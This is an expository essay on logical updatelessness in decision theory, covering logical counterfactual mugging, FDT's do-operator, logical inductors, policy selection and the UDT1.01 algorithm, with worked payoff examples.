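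The limit on proof length takes the place of a logical counterfactual here. When the digit is odd, the statement "if the digit is even, the agent pays" is true of every agent, including those that refuse, because its premise is false. But proving it that way requires a long proof that the digit is odd, which Omega doesn't have, so Omega can prove the statement only by looking at what the agent does.

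The commenter then noticed a serious gap. The person who wrote the model knows that the digit is hard, but the agent does not. For all the agent can prove, there might be a medium proof that the digit is odd. In that case, Omega could prove anything about what the agent does if the digit is even, and would reward every agent, whether it pays or not.

To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no such medium proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that even one statement has no medium proof would show that medium proofs are consistent. An agent limited to short proofs can't show that. So the agent gives the right answer, but it never establishes what would happen if it refused. The commenter took this to be the main problem with logical counterfactual mugging. An agent too weak to calculate the digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard, so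 it can't treat the digit as unconnected to its own reasoning.

The commenter expected logical inductors to have the same trouble, but Demski did not see why. An agent with probabilities could guess that the digit is hard to compute, either from experience or from cryptographers' assumptions about which calculations are hard. If it has no basis for such a guess, it is right to give some probability to Omega working out the digit.

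That probability would have to be very high to change the decision. Let h be the agent's probability that the digit is too hard for Omega, and suppose h is the same for either parity. Paying is worth $4,950, as before. Refusing is worth ½ × (1 − h) × $10,000, since Omega rewards refusers only if the digit is odd and Omega can prove it. Paying is better whenever h is above 1%. The gap therefore prevents a full proof of what each answer leads to, but an agent with even rough probabilities can mostly ignore it. The commenter conceded that Demski might be right.

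### Conditional probabilities over logical facts

If probabilities can replace proofs about the digit, conditional probabilities might replace logical counterfactuals altogether. The agent would treat its own output as an uncertain mathematical fact and estimate how likely its twin is to cooperate given that its own program outputs "cooperate".

Meulemans and colleagues get cooperation between twins in this way, using an ordinary Bayesian mixture of hypotheses. Their agents consider it possible that other agents share parts of their program, perhaps because the same developer built them or because they arrived at the same solution to a similar task. An agent's cooperation is then evidence that its opponent will cooperate. With the payoffs above, if the agent assigns probability s to its opponent making the same choice, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 3 − 2s. Cooperating is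 better when s is above 3/4, so the opponent need not be an exact copy.

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) argues that this tolerance is a reason to prefer conditionals. Real agents can only approximate UDT, and two agents will almost certainly do so differently, so they run different programs. An agent that reasons by counterfactuals supposes a change in its own program's output, which has no effect on the other program, so it defects. An agent that reasons by conditionals can still treat its own choice as evidence of the other's, because both programs approximate the same theory.

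The payoffs determine how good the approximations need to be. Suppose the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either action, and each agent independently follows the recommendation with probability r. The agents then make the same choice with probability r² + (1 − r)². An agent that uses conditionals cooperates when r is 0.9, which makes this probability 0.82, but defects when r is 0.8, which makes it 0.68.

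The essay discusses several ways to rescue counterfactuals. One is to suppose that both agents follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems and approximate it only in hard ones, but they would then have to draw the line between simple and hard in exactly the same place. Another is for an agent to allow for some chance that the two programs are identical, but this chance is tiny because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. Conditionals don't guarantee cooperation either, according to the essay, since agents that developed from different starting principles may be only weakly correlated.

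One commenter thought the argument took the rules for logical graphs too seriously. Such graphs are practical models, and agents can draw them in whatever way helps them make decisions. An agent could presumably treat two similar programs as one. It would then need to decide how similar the programs must be, and conditional probabilities at least offer a way to do that.

Conditionals have weaknesses of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences, such as the statement that a decision function gives an output it does not give. Conditionals also pick up correlations unrelated to what the agent can affect. In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is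 a scandal and can predict the investor perfectly, writes to ask for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or there is one and the investor would refuse.

Once the letter arrives, refusing implies that there is a scandal, so an evidential reasoner pays $100 million to avoid the news that it has lost $150 million. Empirical updatelessness fixes this mistake. Under the prior, a policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average, because the researcher then writes whenever there is no scandal. A policy of refusing costs only $0.6 million, the expected cost of the scandal itself. But the fix depends on the agent learning of the correlation from a letter, and would not help if the agent learned of a similar correlation from a proof.

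### Parfit's hitchhiker and the logical do-operator

FDT uses an intervention in place of a conditional. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do-operator" evaluates an action by setting the action's node to a chosen value, recalculating everything downstream, and leaving the rest alone. FDT does the same in a graph that also has nodes for the outputs of computations. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has this graph, and say that inferring one is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

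In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar (2026) tries to spell out both the operator and the graph. The main example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will take it to the city only if it will pay her once they get there. She can't enforce the agreement. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, she is right 99% of the time, the fare is $1,000, and dying is as bad as losing $1 million. An agent that would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one that would not pay loses $990,000. But an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory will keep its money once it is safely in the city. The driver can foresee this, so she leaves such agents in the desert.

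Hebbar simplifies the payoffs to 1,000 for being rescued and 1 for the fare, and assumes the driver predicts perfectly. An FDT agent intervenes on the node "does my algorithm pay?". The node "I am in the city" is downstream of it, because the driver decided whether to help by predicting the algorithm. The agent has therefore observed something downstream of its intervention before it decides. This can't happen with physical causes, because an action's effects come after the decision, so Pearl's operator never has to handle such an observation.

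The hitchhiker can already see the city. If the operator keeps this observation fixed, setting the node to "no" leaves the agent in the city with its money. Refusing is then worth 1,000 and paying 999, so the agent refuses. The agent pays only if the operator first discards the values of everything downstream of the node. Setting the node to "no" then means that the driver never rescued the agent, so refusing is worth 0 and paying is still worth 999.

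Hebbar is less sure whether the operator should also cut the node's links to whatever is upstream of it. If it doesn't, the result is a form of conditioning with the downstream facts forgotten. The two versions disagree about logical XOR blackmail, in which an agent finds a proof, early in its life, that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money does nothing to keep it alive. An agent that conditions burns the money anyway, because doing so is evidence that it will live. An agent that cuts the upstream links keeps its $10. (Hebbar doubts that an agent could ever find such a proof unless burning the money really did affect its survival.)

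| Method | Pays the driver? | Burns the $10? | Pays after finding that the digit of pi is even? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the action | No | Yes | No |
| Forget downstream facts, then condition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forget downstream facts, cut upstream links, then condition | Yes | No | No |

The last column is the same for every method. A digit of pi doesn't depend on anything the agent decides, so the operator doesn't forget it. Once the agent knows that the digit is even, paying Omega just costs it $100. Hebbar concludes that an agent following the theory pays the driver without any logical updatelessness, but pays in logical counterfactual mugging only if logical updatelessness is added. In its full form, the theory never updates on observations but updates to some extent on logical arguments, so it is unclear how it should treat a calculator's output, which is an observation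 that carries logical information.

The operator may still need some mathematical ignorance, because somebody has to supply the graph. Hebbar suggests starting with an intuitive guess, then checking it against the agent's probabilities. If two facts are independent in the graph once a third is known, they should be independent in the agent's beliefs too. But an agent that already knows all three facts gives them probabilities close to 0 or 1, which reveal almost nothing about how the facts are related. The agent would have to go back to a state in which it did not know them, such as an earlier stage of a logical inductor.

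An alternative is to call two facts dependent if their shortest proofs share parts, which works even for facts the agent knows. One commenter objected that this can detect only positive dependence, because a proof of one fact never makes another fact harder to prove, whereas one event can make another less probable.

### Where the digit differs from the coin

The hitchhiker result suggests separating easy cases from hard ones instead by whether the fact the agent knows depends on its choice. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent calculates what the predictor has done and then treats the result as settled. But the prediction is downstream of the agent's algorithm, just as the rescue is, so an operator that forgets downstream facts should forget the simulation's result, and the agent should take one box. The agent then ignores a mathematical fact it has calculated, but only because that fact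 depends on its choice. A good account of dependence would be enough for this problem, but not for logical counterfactual mugging or the paperclip maximizer that knows the millionth digit of pi, because no choice affects those digits.

This undercuts half of the claim that logical counterfactuals separate the two kinds of updatelessness. An agent that faces predictors needs to work out how their predictions depend on its choice, whether the uncertain fact is a coin flip or a digit. A puzzle's rules can specify this dependence in both cases, and if they don't, the coin version is incomplete too.

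The other half of the claim, about altered mathematics, is too strong as stated. Suppose an agent chooses its policy before calculating the digit. It gives "odd" and "even" a probability of ½ each and considers what each policy would bring in either case. Both cases are possible as far as the agent knows, so ordinary conditional probabilities are enough. Omega does need a logical counterfactual if the digit is odd, but in Nesov's version it gets one by overriding the agent's calculation, and an agent that knows this rule can take it into account.

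An agent that has already calculated the digit is worse off. If it tries to imagine the digit being different, it needs a theory of impossible worlds, which nobody has. Alternatively, it can go back to the probabilities it had before the calculation, if it kept them. Logical updatelessness therefore depends less on logical counterfactuals than on having early beliefs about mathematics that are good enough for choosing a policy.

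## Choosing a policy from early mathematical beliefs

To be updateless about a digit of pi, an agent has to choose using the beliefs it held before it calculated the digit. In the coin version, the agent knew less before the toss but could reason just as well. An agent that learns by calculating knew less in the past and was also worse at reasoning.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) argues that this is what makes logical updatelessness hard. In the simple models that define updatelessness clearly, the agent is logically omniscient and learns only by observation, so it is as capable at the start as it will ever be. It picks a function from observations to actions, and its later selves can follow that function blindly. In counterfactual mugging, the whole function is "if asked, pay".

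An agent that is still learning mathematics can't write down a response to everything it might later work out. Thirty yes-or-no calculations have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and the agent will also later use theorems and methods it has not thought of yet. So it has to choose a program and let the program do reasoning that it can't yet do. Garrabrant describes an empirically updateless agent as handing control to a simple policy it understands, and a logically updateless agent as handing it to a more powerful agent it does not understand. He calls problems of this kind "robust delegation". The usual example is a person trying to direct a more capable AI.

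Slepnev's AI had an easy case of this problem because it only had to decide whether the program it wrote to face Omega should pay. In general, the early agent must decide what its successor should do with results that the early agent can't foresee. Garrabrant adds that a reflectively consistent agent needs a single centre of control throughout its life. This centre must be simple enough for the early agent to run, and the later agent must keep using its greater abilities on the centre's behalf.

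The argument shows that the early agent has a harder job, but the job may still be possible. People often rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and they do well if they are good at choosing experts. The early agent likewise needs beliefs good enough to choose a program, and logical inductors are the natural candidate for producing them.

### Two obstacles for logical inductors

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* credits Garrabrant with identifying two obstacles to building a decision theory on logical inductors: reasoning sensibly about actions the agent doesn't take, and being updateless about computations.

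Untaken actions cause trouble even in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent takes whichever bill its inductor's prices favour. A trader that starts with most of the money in the market can keep the agent taking the $5 forever. The trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, which is true, and nothing if it takes the $10, which is false. The market cancels the bets about the $10 whenever the agent takes the $5, so the trader never loses money on the false bet, and no other trader has enough money to correct the price.

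Exploration fixes this. If the agent takes an action whenever the market gives that action a probability below 1%, the market gets evidence of what taking the $10 yields, and the agent ends up taking the $10 at least 99% of the time. But exploration goes wrong if someone rewards the agent for being predictable. Suppose the agent also gets $100 times the market's probability that it will take the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would get about $105. The market can't predict when the agent will explore, though, so on those occasions the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes. The $10 therefore always looks $5 better, and the agent settles on taking it, for a total of about $10.

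A more powerful predictor removes that difficulty, because it can foresee the exploration and adjust the bonus. The obstacle about computations remains, as the following example shows. A bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent knows its value when it acts, but the predictor does not. The predictor is otherwise far more capable, and can tell exactly what the agent would do if given either value. The agent again takes $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100 multiplied by the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

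| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Take the $10 on 0 and the $5 on 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

An agent that learns from the results of its actions ends up in the top row. When the bit is 1, nothing it does now affects what it would have done if the bit had been 0, so it takes the $10. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus to earn, so it also takes the $10. Before it learns the bit, it can foresee this and would rather commit to taking the $5 if the bit is 0, so it is not reflectively consistent.

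People face versions of this game whenever they keep secrets. If someone refuses to discuss a subject only when they have something to hide, their refusal reveals that they are hiding something. To keep the secret, they also have to refuse when they have nothing to hide, even though this may seem rude. Poker players do something similar when they play a weak hand as they would a strong one.

If the bit were an ordinary coin toss, UDT would solve the game by going back to the prior and choosing the third policy. A logical inductor has no such prior. Its prices change as theorems are proved, but also as traders gain and lose money and new traders join the market, so its current prices are not just an original set of probabilities with the refuted possibilities removed.

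*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* asks whether solving the problem of untaken actions would solve this one too. It suggests a partial substitute for updatelessness in which the agent uses a logical counterfactual to work out what it would have earned under a different strategy. This approach makes logical updatelessness depend on a theory of logical counterfactuals. Garrabrant looked instead for an inductor with a proper prior.

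### Why universal inductors failed

He had proposed one in *Universal Inductors*. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that never sees any theorems. At every stage, it is a full probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. To make it reason about arithmetic, one lets each position in the string stand for a sentence and conditions on the theorems of arithmetic. Conditioning on the theorems of set theory gives an inductor for set theory instead. An agent could therefore go back to the distribution it had before any conditioning, as a Bayesian goes back to a prior.

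The natural next step was to build UDT on this distribution. One part of the agent would prove theorems. Another part would use the unconditioned distribution to choose a function from possible lists of theorems to actions. The agent would then apply this function to the list of theorems it had proved.

This fails in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, because the distribution gives simple strings more probability. A short program can print the parities of all the digits of pi, so in the limit a universal inductor gives that infinite string some positive probability. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, and the agent has seen a long run of the parities. The total probability of other strings that match the run but differ later shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Once it falls below one in a trillion, the agent is more than 99.9% sure of every later parity. An agent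 with a powerful universal inductor can therefore predict later parities from earlier ones without knowing any arithmetic.

The distribution represents uncertainty about which mathematical theory holds, whereas the mugging requires uncertainty about what a particular calculation will output. Leaving out the theorems removes only knowledge of which theory holds. One commenter still thought uncertainty about whole theories had been a useful analogy for uncertainty about long calculations, but that the field had outgrown it.

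It is also hard to make such an agent believe that the digit is different. Its traders include every efficient way of calculating or estimating pi, including some that check their own work and some too obscure for anyone to recognise. If Omega edits only the traders it can find, the rest will still give the true digit. Two agents with the same beliefs could then get different rewards because Omega edited more of the traders in one than in the other. Nesov's method of replacing a single calculation with the answer "even" has no obvious equivalent here.

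A universal inductor would be unsure of a distant digit if stopped early enough. An ordinary logical inductor would be too, so the uncertainty comes from stopping early.

### Policy selection

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, built a decision procedure on early stopping. Let n be the number of days the agent can run its logical inductor before it has to act, and let f(n) be a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of n. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that has a million days would stop after about 20 to choose its policy. The procedure has four steps:

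1. Run the inductor for f(n) days.
2. Consider a list of policies. Each is a program that takes the full set of prices on day n and returns an action.
3. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prices on day f(n). Occasionally choose one at random instead, at moments the early market can't predict.
4. Run the inductor to day n, give its prices to the chosen policy, and take the action that the policy returns.

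In the notation used for UDT 1.1, the usual choice is

policy = argmax over p of E_f(n)(U | policy = p)

and the action is policy(P_n), where E_f(n) is the expected value under the early prices and P_n is the full set of later prices.

The early market may be too small to price sentences about the actual problem, so the agent judges each policy by how well it would do in an unspecified problem with the same cutoff. The list of policies also has to grow slowly as n grows, because if it is too long, the policy that looks best may just be the one the market has overrated most. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can profit by betting against overrated policies, which lowers their prices.

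Most of the reasoning goes into the later prices, which a policy can use. A policy might be as simple as "take the action that the day-n prices favour", which makes the agent updateful. In the game with the secret bit, the early prices don't reveal the bit, so the policy chosen from them can be to take the $5 on a 0 and the $10 on a 1. In a straight bet on a digit, the chosen policy can be "look up the digit, then bet on it".

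In logical counterfactual mugging, the agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard to calculate in f(n) days. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it learns to take one box if the predictor has enough computing power to reproduce the early choice of policy. If the predictor fills the box for anyone at least 95% likely to take one box, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes a little less than 5% of the time, which adds almost $50 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the agent's probability of taking one box, the agent does best by taking one box every time.

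Another of Demski's examples shows that policy selection can fail if the early market contains too much information. A creator wants an agent that plants flowers, but gives it some unrelated goal. The creator then reads the agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. For the agent, planting is worse than not planting, but better than never existing. Policy selection gives the right answer if the early market's beliefs leave open whether the creator ran the agent. But if the agent starts with axioms about itself, or with input from its senses, it may already be able to infer that it exists. Planting then looks like a loss with no benefit, and the creator won't run an agent that reasons this way.

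Paul Christiano commented that he thought the proposal was very close to UDT 2, an informal version of UDT in which policies are programs and the agent decides how long to think before choosing one. Demski replied that policy selection is precisely defined and "mostly updateless", and that f determines how updateless it is.

He thought it left some problems unsolved, including Troll Bridge. In this problem, an agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if the agent crosses only because it is exploring. Crossing for any other reason is safe, so the agent should cross. But suppose the early market has a proof that crossing leads to 0. The agent then chooses a policy of staying put, so it would cross only if it were exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge. This means that if "crossing leads to 0"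 is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove it outright, as in the five-and-ten problem, and it refuses to cross.

A slower-growing f only delays this, because the early market eventually runs long enough to find the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Christiano doubted it, asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial money favored crossing. Demski expected that trader to lose its money as soon as the market accepted a proof that crossing was bad. If he is right, choosing a policy early deals with the obstacle about computations but not fully with the one about untaken actions.

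*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also proposes that an agent can evaluate logical counterfactuals by returning to a stage at which it didn't yet know its own choice and using ordinary conditional probabilities to estimate what would follow from each policy. Each stopping time gives a somewhat different picture of what depends on what, and Demski saw no basis for calling any one picture correct. If that is right, logical updatelessness may not need a single true theory of logical counterfactuals, but it does need a good stopping time, which the procedure doesn't supply. Demski called the procedure "just a dirty trick" for this reason.

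### How long to think before choosing

A longer early run gives the agent better beliefs but makes it more likely to learn something it would have been better off ignoring. An agent with a shorter run pays in more muggings, including some where the alternative is absurd.

In Demski's example of a large pseudorandom number that may be prime, one extra check, for divisibility by 3, changed the agent's decision from refusing to paying. Further tests can favor either decision. Suppose the number again has 100 digits, the stakes are the same, and the agent tests for divisibility by every prime below a million. For about 96% of randomly chosen numbers of this size, it finds a factor, so it knows the number is composite and refuses. The other 4% have about a one-in-nine chance of being prime, and paying gains about $980 on average across this group.

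A modern computer can determine in a fraction of a second whether a 100-digit number is prime, so limited computing power won't keep an agent uncertain about such a question for long. An agent that wants to choose its policy while still uncertain has to do so almost at once, when it knows little else about the problem.

*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* discusses the same difficulty with pi. It seems right to pay Omega over the trillionth digit but silly to pay over the third, which most people know is 4, and it is hard to say where to draw the line. An agent that decides it need not pay over digits it has memorised will do worse in these problems as it memorises more, and its earlier self would have wanted to prevent that.

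The essay proposes basing the early beliefs on as much thinking as it takes to understand the question, multiplied by a modest constant. An agent that gets 12 seconds for a question about the trillionth digit would get 15 for the quadrillionth, because that number takes only slightly longer to write. Neither is enough time to calculate the digit, so the agent pays. But if Omega bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent knows the answer as soon as it reads the number, so it keeps its money. The essay argues that requiring more updatelessness would be unfair, because an agent with any less time couldn't understand Omega's question.

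A drawback is that the answer depends on how Omega words the question. In the essay's example, the agent pays if Omega says "billionth" to name the digit. If Omega instead spends months saying "one plus one plus one" to name the same digit, the agent has had time to calculate it by the time Omega finishes, so it refuses.

The rule also doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, which matters in the prime example. Checking whether a number is divisible by a given small number, such as 3, takes one pass through its digits. An agent with time for one pass and an agent with time for ten both spend time proportional to the length of the question, but they can reach opposite decisions about the same number. The rule does clearly separate easy questions from very hard ones, which would be enough for many muggings.

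In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier stage of the inductor to decide how to use the stage that chooses the policy. Martín Soto, who had tried adding such layers, replied that they better protect the agent from knowledge it should ignore but leave the first decision to a stage with worse judgement. The trade-off remains, and the agent still has to decide how fast f should grow. Another commenter suggested looking for muggings at the very beginning and committing immediately. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise a mugging.

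Soto thinks the problem has no general solution. A market state can be too early, having updated on too little information, or too late, having updated on too much. To know exactly which information to use, an agent must either have thought about all of it already or have been lucky with its prior. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he adds that agents with different priors will choose different information to act on, and he sees no rule for deciding between them that doesn't rely on somebody's beliefs.

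Soto's argument excludes a rule that works for every prior and every environment, but an agent could still have a cutoff that works well in the problems it is likely to face. Demski was looking for something like this when he wrote that it would be better to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. He thought an agent that was too updateless could give up control to beings that don't exist, and one that was too updateful could miss chances to cooperate.

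### A terrible prior

A good cutoff is useful only if the beliefs at that point are good enough for choosing a policy. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the desirable properties of logical inductors hold only in the limit or asymptotically, and that the bounds on how quickly they take effect are poor. Their algorithm also has no way to direct its computation toward the questions that matter for choosing a policy.

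Suppose two logical inductors stop on the same early day, one pricing "the 10,001st digit of pi is even" at 50 cents and the other at 99.5 cents. Both satisfy the definition of a logical inductor, since no price on a single day can violate it. With the usual stakes of $100 against $10,000, paying is the better policy only if the price is below about 99 cents. An agent using the first inductor therefore commits to paying and an agent using the second commits to refusing, although neither inductor has done any work on the digit that would justify its price.

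Demski and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that the "prior" of a computationally uncertain agent "is terrible". They question whether the agent should do what it would have committed to at the start, when its judgements were basically arbitrary.

Demski had described what better early beliefs would look like in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). At a minimum, they should reflect how unreliable they are. The agent could then choose a policy of waiting until it had thought for longer, rather than committing hastily. Ideally, its early beliefs would also allow for everything it might later work out, so that the policy it chose would respond well to each result. He reported that nobody had found beliefs like this.

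A bad prior can also ruin empirical updatelessness, as Lizard World shows, but thinking about which prior to adopt doesn't reveal how a coin will land. A logically omniscient agent or its designer can work out every consequence of a proposed prior, and the agent can still be updateless about the toss. If a digit of pi replaces the coin, the agent might discover the digit while trying to improve its prior. In general, the thinking that would make the agent's early beliefs trustworthy can also remove the ignorance it needs. The empirical solution relies on an agent that has finished thinking before it starts to observe, so it doesn't carry over to the logical case.

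Demski and colleagues leave open the possibility of logical updatelessness. They want a bad prior to do little harm once the agent has better information, and their model for this is the version of counterfactual mugging with demonstration tosses. If an agent treated its calculations the way UDT 1.1 treats those tosses, it would act on the results except where it expected to gain by ignoring them. Defining such an agent first requires specifying what counts as an observation when the agent learns by thinking.

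## Treating the results of one's own reasoning as observations

A puzzle about a coin comes with a list of what the agent might see, and a policy gives one action for each item on the list. An agent that learns by thinking has no such list. Demski and colleagues point out that a set of known propositions, such as proved theorems, doesn't summarise what such an agent knows. Two agents can accept the same axioms and have seen the same things, yet only one suspects that a certain large number is prime, because it has thought about the number for longer.

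Demski and his co-authors therefore treat the agent's whole belief state as its observation. For a logical inductor, this is the full list of prices on a given day, so a policy is a function from price lists to actions. For example, a policy might map a list with "the digit is even" at 99.9 cents and "Omega is asking for money" at $1 to the action of paying.

UDT needs a probability for each observation to compare policies, and a logical inductor can't supply one for each of its own possible price lists. Suppose the inductor prices 1,000 sentences, each to the nearest cent. Each sentence has 101 possible prices, so there are 101^1000, or about 10^2004, conceivable lists. Even if logic rules out most of them, far more than 1,000 remain. A sentence that spells out one list must also contain 1,000 prices, so it is much longer than any sentence the inductor prices at that stage. Waiting doesn't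 help, because by the time the inductor can price a sentence that long, its own price list is longer too.

### Plannable and unplanned observations

The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor (2024) approached the difficulty in *UDT1.01* by asking which observations an agent can plan for. Diffractor began the work to help Demski and Martín Soto turn UDT into an algorithm that a computer might one day run.

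An observation here is any data that can affect what the agent does. It is plannable if the agent can fix a response to it in advance, as an entry in a table, and unplanned if the agent can't or hasn't. "The coin landed heads" is plannable, but the agent's estimate of what a policy of paying is worth is usually unplanned. The agent has in effect observed the estimate, since a different one would have changed its choice, but its table has no row for it.

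The outputs of long computations are usually unplanned because the agent needs them to fill in the table. To choose an entry, it has to compute the entry's consequences, and the result is new data. It could add rows for these results, such as "if paying looks worth $45, pay" and "if paying looks worth −$10, refuse". But then it has to compute the consequences of a table with those rows, including how refusing after the low estimate affects the branches where it gets the high one, and those results need rows too. However large the table becomes, the agent needs some unplanned data to fill it in. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the early prices are unplanned data of this kind, because the agent uses them to choose a policy but no policy determines how it responds to them.

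The table is unmanageable even without rows for calculations. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions each day for ten days and sees a 0 or a 1 after each choice. It could face any of 1,023 histories when it chooses, so it has 2^1023 policies, or about 10^308. If the chance of each observation can depend on the whole policy, a full description of the environment takes roughly 10^311 numbers. *UDT1.01* points out that UDT 1.1 uses all this information about its environment despite being "updateless". The problem description includes the information from the start, and nobody explains where it came from.

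No method can do well in every environment of this kind. For any policy, some environment rewards an agent that follows the policy exactly and punishes any deviation. An agent that must learn which environment it is in would have to meet contradictory demands before it had any evidence. Diffractor concluded that progress required ruling out most environments and looking for an algorithm that does well in the rest.

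### The UDT1.01 algorithm

The main restriction is that the agent's choices have separate effects. If the agent becomes ten percentage points more likely to take some action in one situation, the chance of a given observation elsewhere changes by a fixed amount, whatever the agent does in its other situations. This relationship is called affine. Where the relationship isn't exactly affine, the agent can use an affine approximation near the policy it expects to follow, much as a tangent approximates a curve. In the ten-day example, the agent then needs about a million numbers instead of 10^311, one for the effect of each of 1,023 choices on what follows each of 1,023 histories.

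Separate effects on probabilities don't guarantee separate effects on utility. In one of Diffractor's examples, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster's chance of being prepared equals the agent's chance of fighting, p. The agent's expected utility is

0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

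which is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. An agent that treats the monster's preparations as settled would fight whenever they were less than 50% likely. If it also predicted itself accurately, it would end up fighting half the time and average 0.5, no better than never fighting.

Diffractor's agent instead asks whether fighting slightly more often would raise its expected utility. It concludes that it would if it thinks p is below 1/4, and that it wouldn't if it thinks p is above 1/4. It then takes the favoured action outright, even though a small change might have been enough. If it predicts itself well over many rounds, its estimate of p settles near 1/4, because it fights when the estimate drops below 1/4 and plays safe when the estimate rises above it. It therefore fights about a quarter of the time without randomizing.

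UDT1.01 applies the same idea to any situation. It estimates how a small increase in the probability of each action would change expected utility, then takes the action with the largest gain. Four kinds of effect go into the total:

- effects on what happens next
- effects on the past, through a predictor that foresaw the choice, as when a driver rescues a hitchhiker who will pay her
- effects on other branches, as in counterfactual mugging
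- a correction for cases where an earlier self expected its later self to overlook the special value of an early commitment

The agent's successive selves may disagree about these effects because they have thought for different lengths of time. For each effect, UDT1.01 uses the beliefs of the most recent self that could still make a commitment and had not yet seen the outcome. For ordinary consequences, that is the present self. In counterfactual mugging, paying $10 is an ordinary consequence, but the $100 lies in another branch, so the agent values it using the beliefs it held just before learning how the coin landed. A later self would dismiss the $100 as impossible, while a much earlier one would have preferred to wait and commit with better information.

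Policy selection uses one early stopping time for the whole policy, whereas this rule finds the latest suitable self for each effect. The rule is clearest for a coin, because there is a definite last moment before the agent sees the result. A long calculation may have no such moment. For instance, as an agent tests a large number for small factors, its probability that the number is prime changes in steps, and each step produces a slightly better informed self that is still unsure of the answer.

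The commitments aren't absolute either. If keeping one now does far more harm than the earlier self expected, the harm can outweigh the benefits elsewhere. An agent might keep a promise even if one person dies as a result, but break it to save the world.

This approach also lets the agent ignore much of the detail about other branches. An early self may not know when a habit of keeping secrets would help, but it can estimate that the habit helps on average. This resembles the update rule in infra-Bayesianism, which replaces everything in the ruled-out branches with a single number for their expected value. In the ten-day example, the agent would need only one or two thousand numbers to record how each possible later choice affects its present expected utility.

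### What the algorithm guarantees

The guarantee concerns small changes to how an agent responds after a given history. Whatever mixture of algorithms the agent might be using there, it estimates that adding a little UDT1.01 does at least as well as adding a little of any other algorithm. That includes an algorithm that commits to an action in advance and ignores all later thought. The guarantee matters because Diffractor wanted an agent that never regrets its ability to think, meaning one that does not do worse than a fixed plan merely because it calculated something.

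Even with this guarantee, the agent can miss the best policy. In the button problem, an agent that expects to press red on its other turn still gains by pressing red on this one, so UDT1.01 can get $5 instead of $10, just as UDT 1.0 can. Diffractor accepted such failures so that the algorithm wouldn't have to search through every policy, and expected that steady improvement would usually lead to a good policy when there were many situations in which to adjust the agent's actions.

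The assumption of separate effects also limits how much an agent has to obey its early beliefs. Suppose each of 20 later decisions could raise the chance of some early event by ten percentage points, whatever the other decisions were. A policy that made all 20 in the right way would raise it by 200 points, which is impossible. If the effects are separate, the influence of all later decisions on the probability of any one event adds up to at most 100 points, so most of those decisions must have little influence on it.

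In this setting, the thought that every later choice decides the same early event can't bind an agent to a bad early plan forever. Lizards who withheld their entire reward after a single lapse, for example, would violate the assumption that choices have separate effects, because the effect of each choice would depend on all the others. But this holds only if the effects really are separate. Otherwise, an approximation around the agent's expected policy can still assign a huge influence to every choice, and the agent may then keep its first plan however much it learns.

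Diffractor considered the assumptions behind the guarantee worryingly strong. The algorithm also depends on good estimates of the four effects. A logical inductor is the natural source of these estimates, but Diffractor could not connect it to the algorithm. The fifth post partly addressed the size problem by having an inductor hold implicit beliefs about a huge number of possibilities, with the agent working out particular ones when it needs them. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the sequence's page lists only the first five.

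### Why a logical inductor comes to favour more thought

Diffractor also argued that an agent should usually think for longer before deciding. Suppose one action is worth $5 for certain. Another currently looks worth $4, but after an hour's thought the agent will learn that it is worth either $10 or −$2, with equal probability. An agent that decides now takes the $5. If it waits, it will take the second action if that turns out to be worth $10 and the first otherwise, so waiting is worth ½ × $10 + ½ × $5 = $7.50.

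In general, let V_now(a) be the agent's present estimate of action a, V_later(a) its estimate after more thought, and E_now an average under its present beliefs. Then

E_now[max over a of V_later(a)] ≥ max over a of E_now[V_later(a)] = max over a of V_now(a)

The inequality holds because the agent can choose a different action for each result of its thinking. The equality means that the agent's present estimate of an action's value is the average of the later estimates it expects. Logical inductors satisfy this equality in the limit. If the agent is choosing among few enough actions, its inductor therefore eventually assigns waiting at least as high a value as deciding at once.

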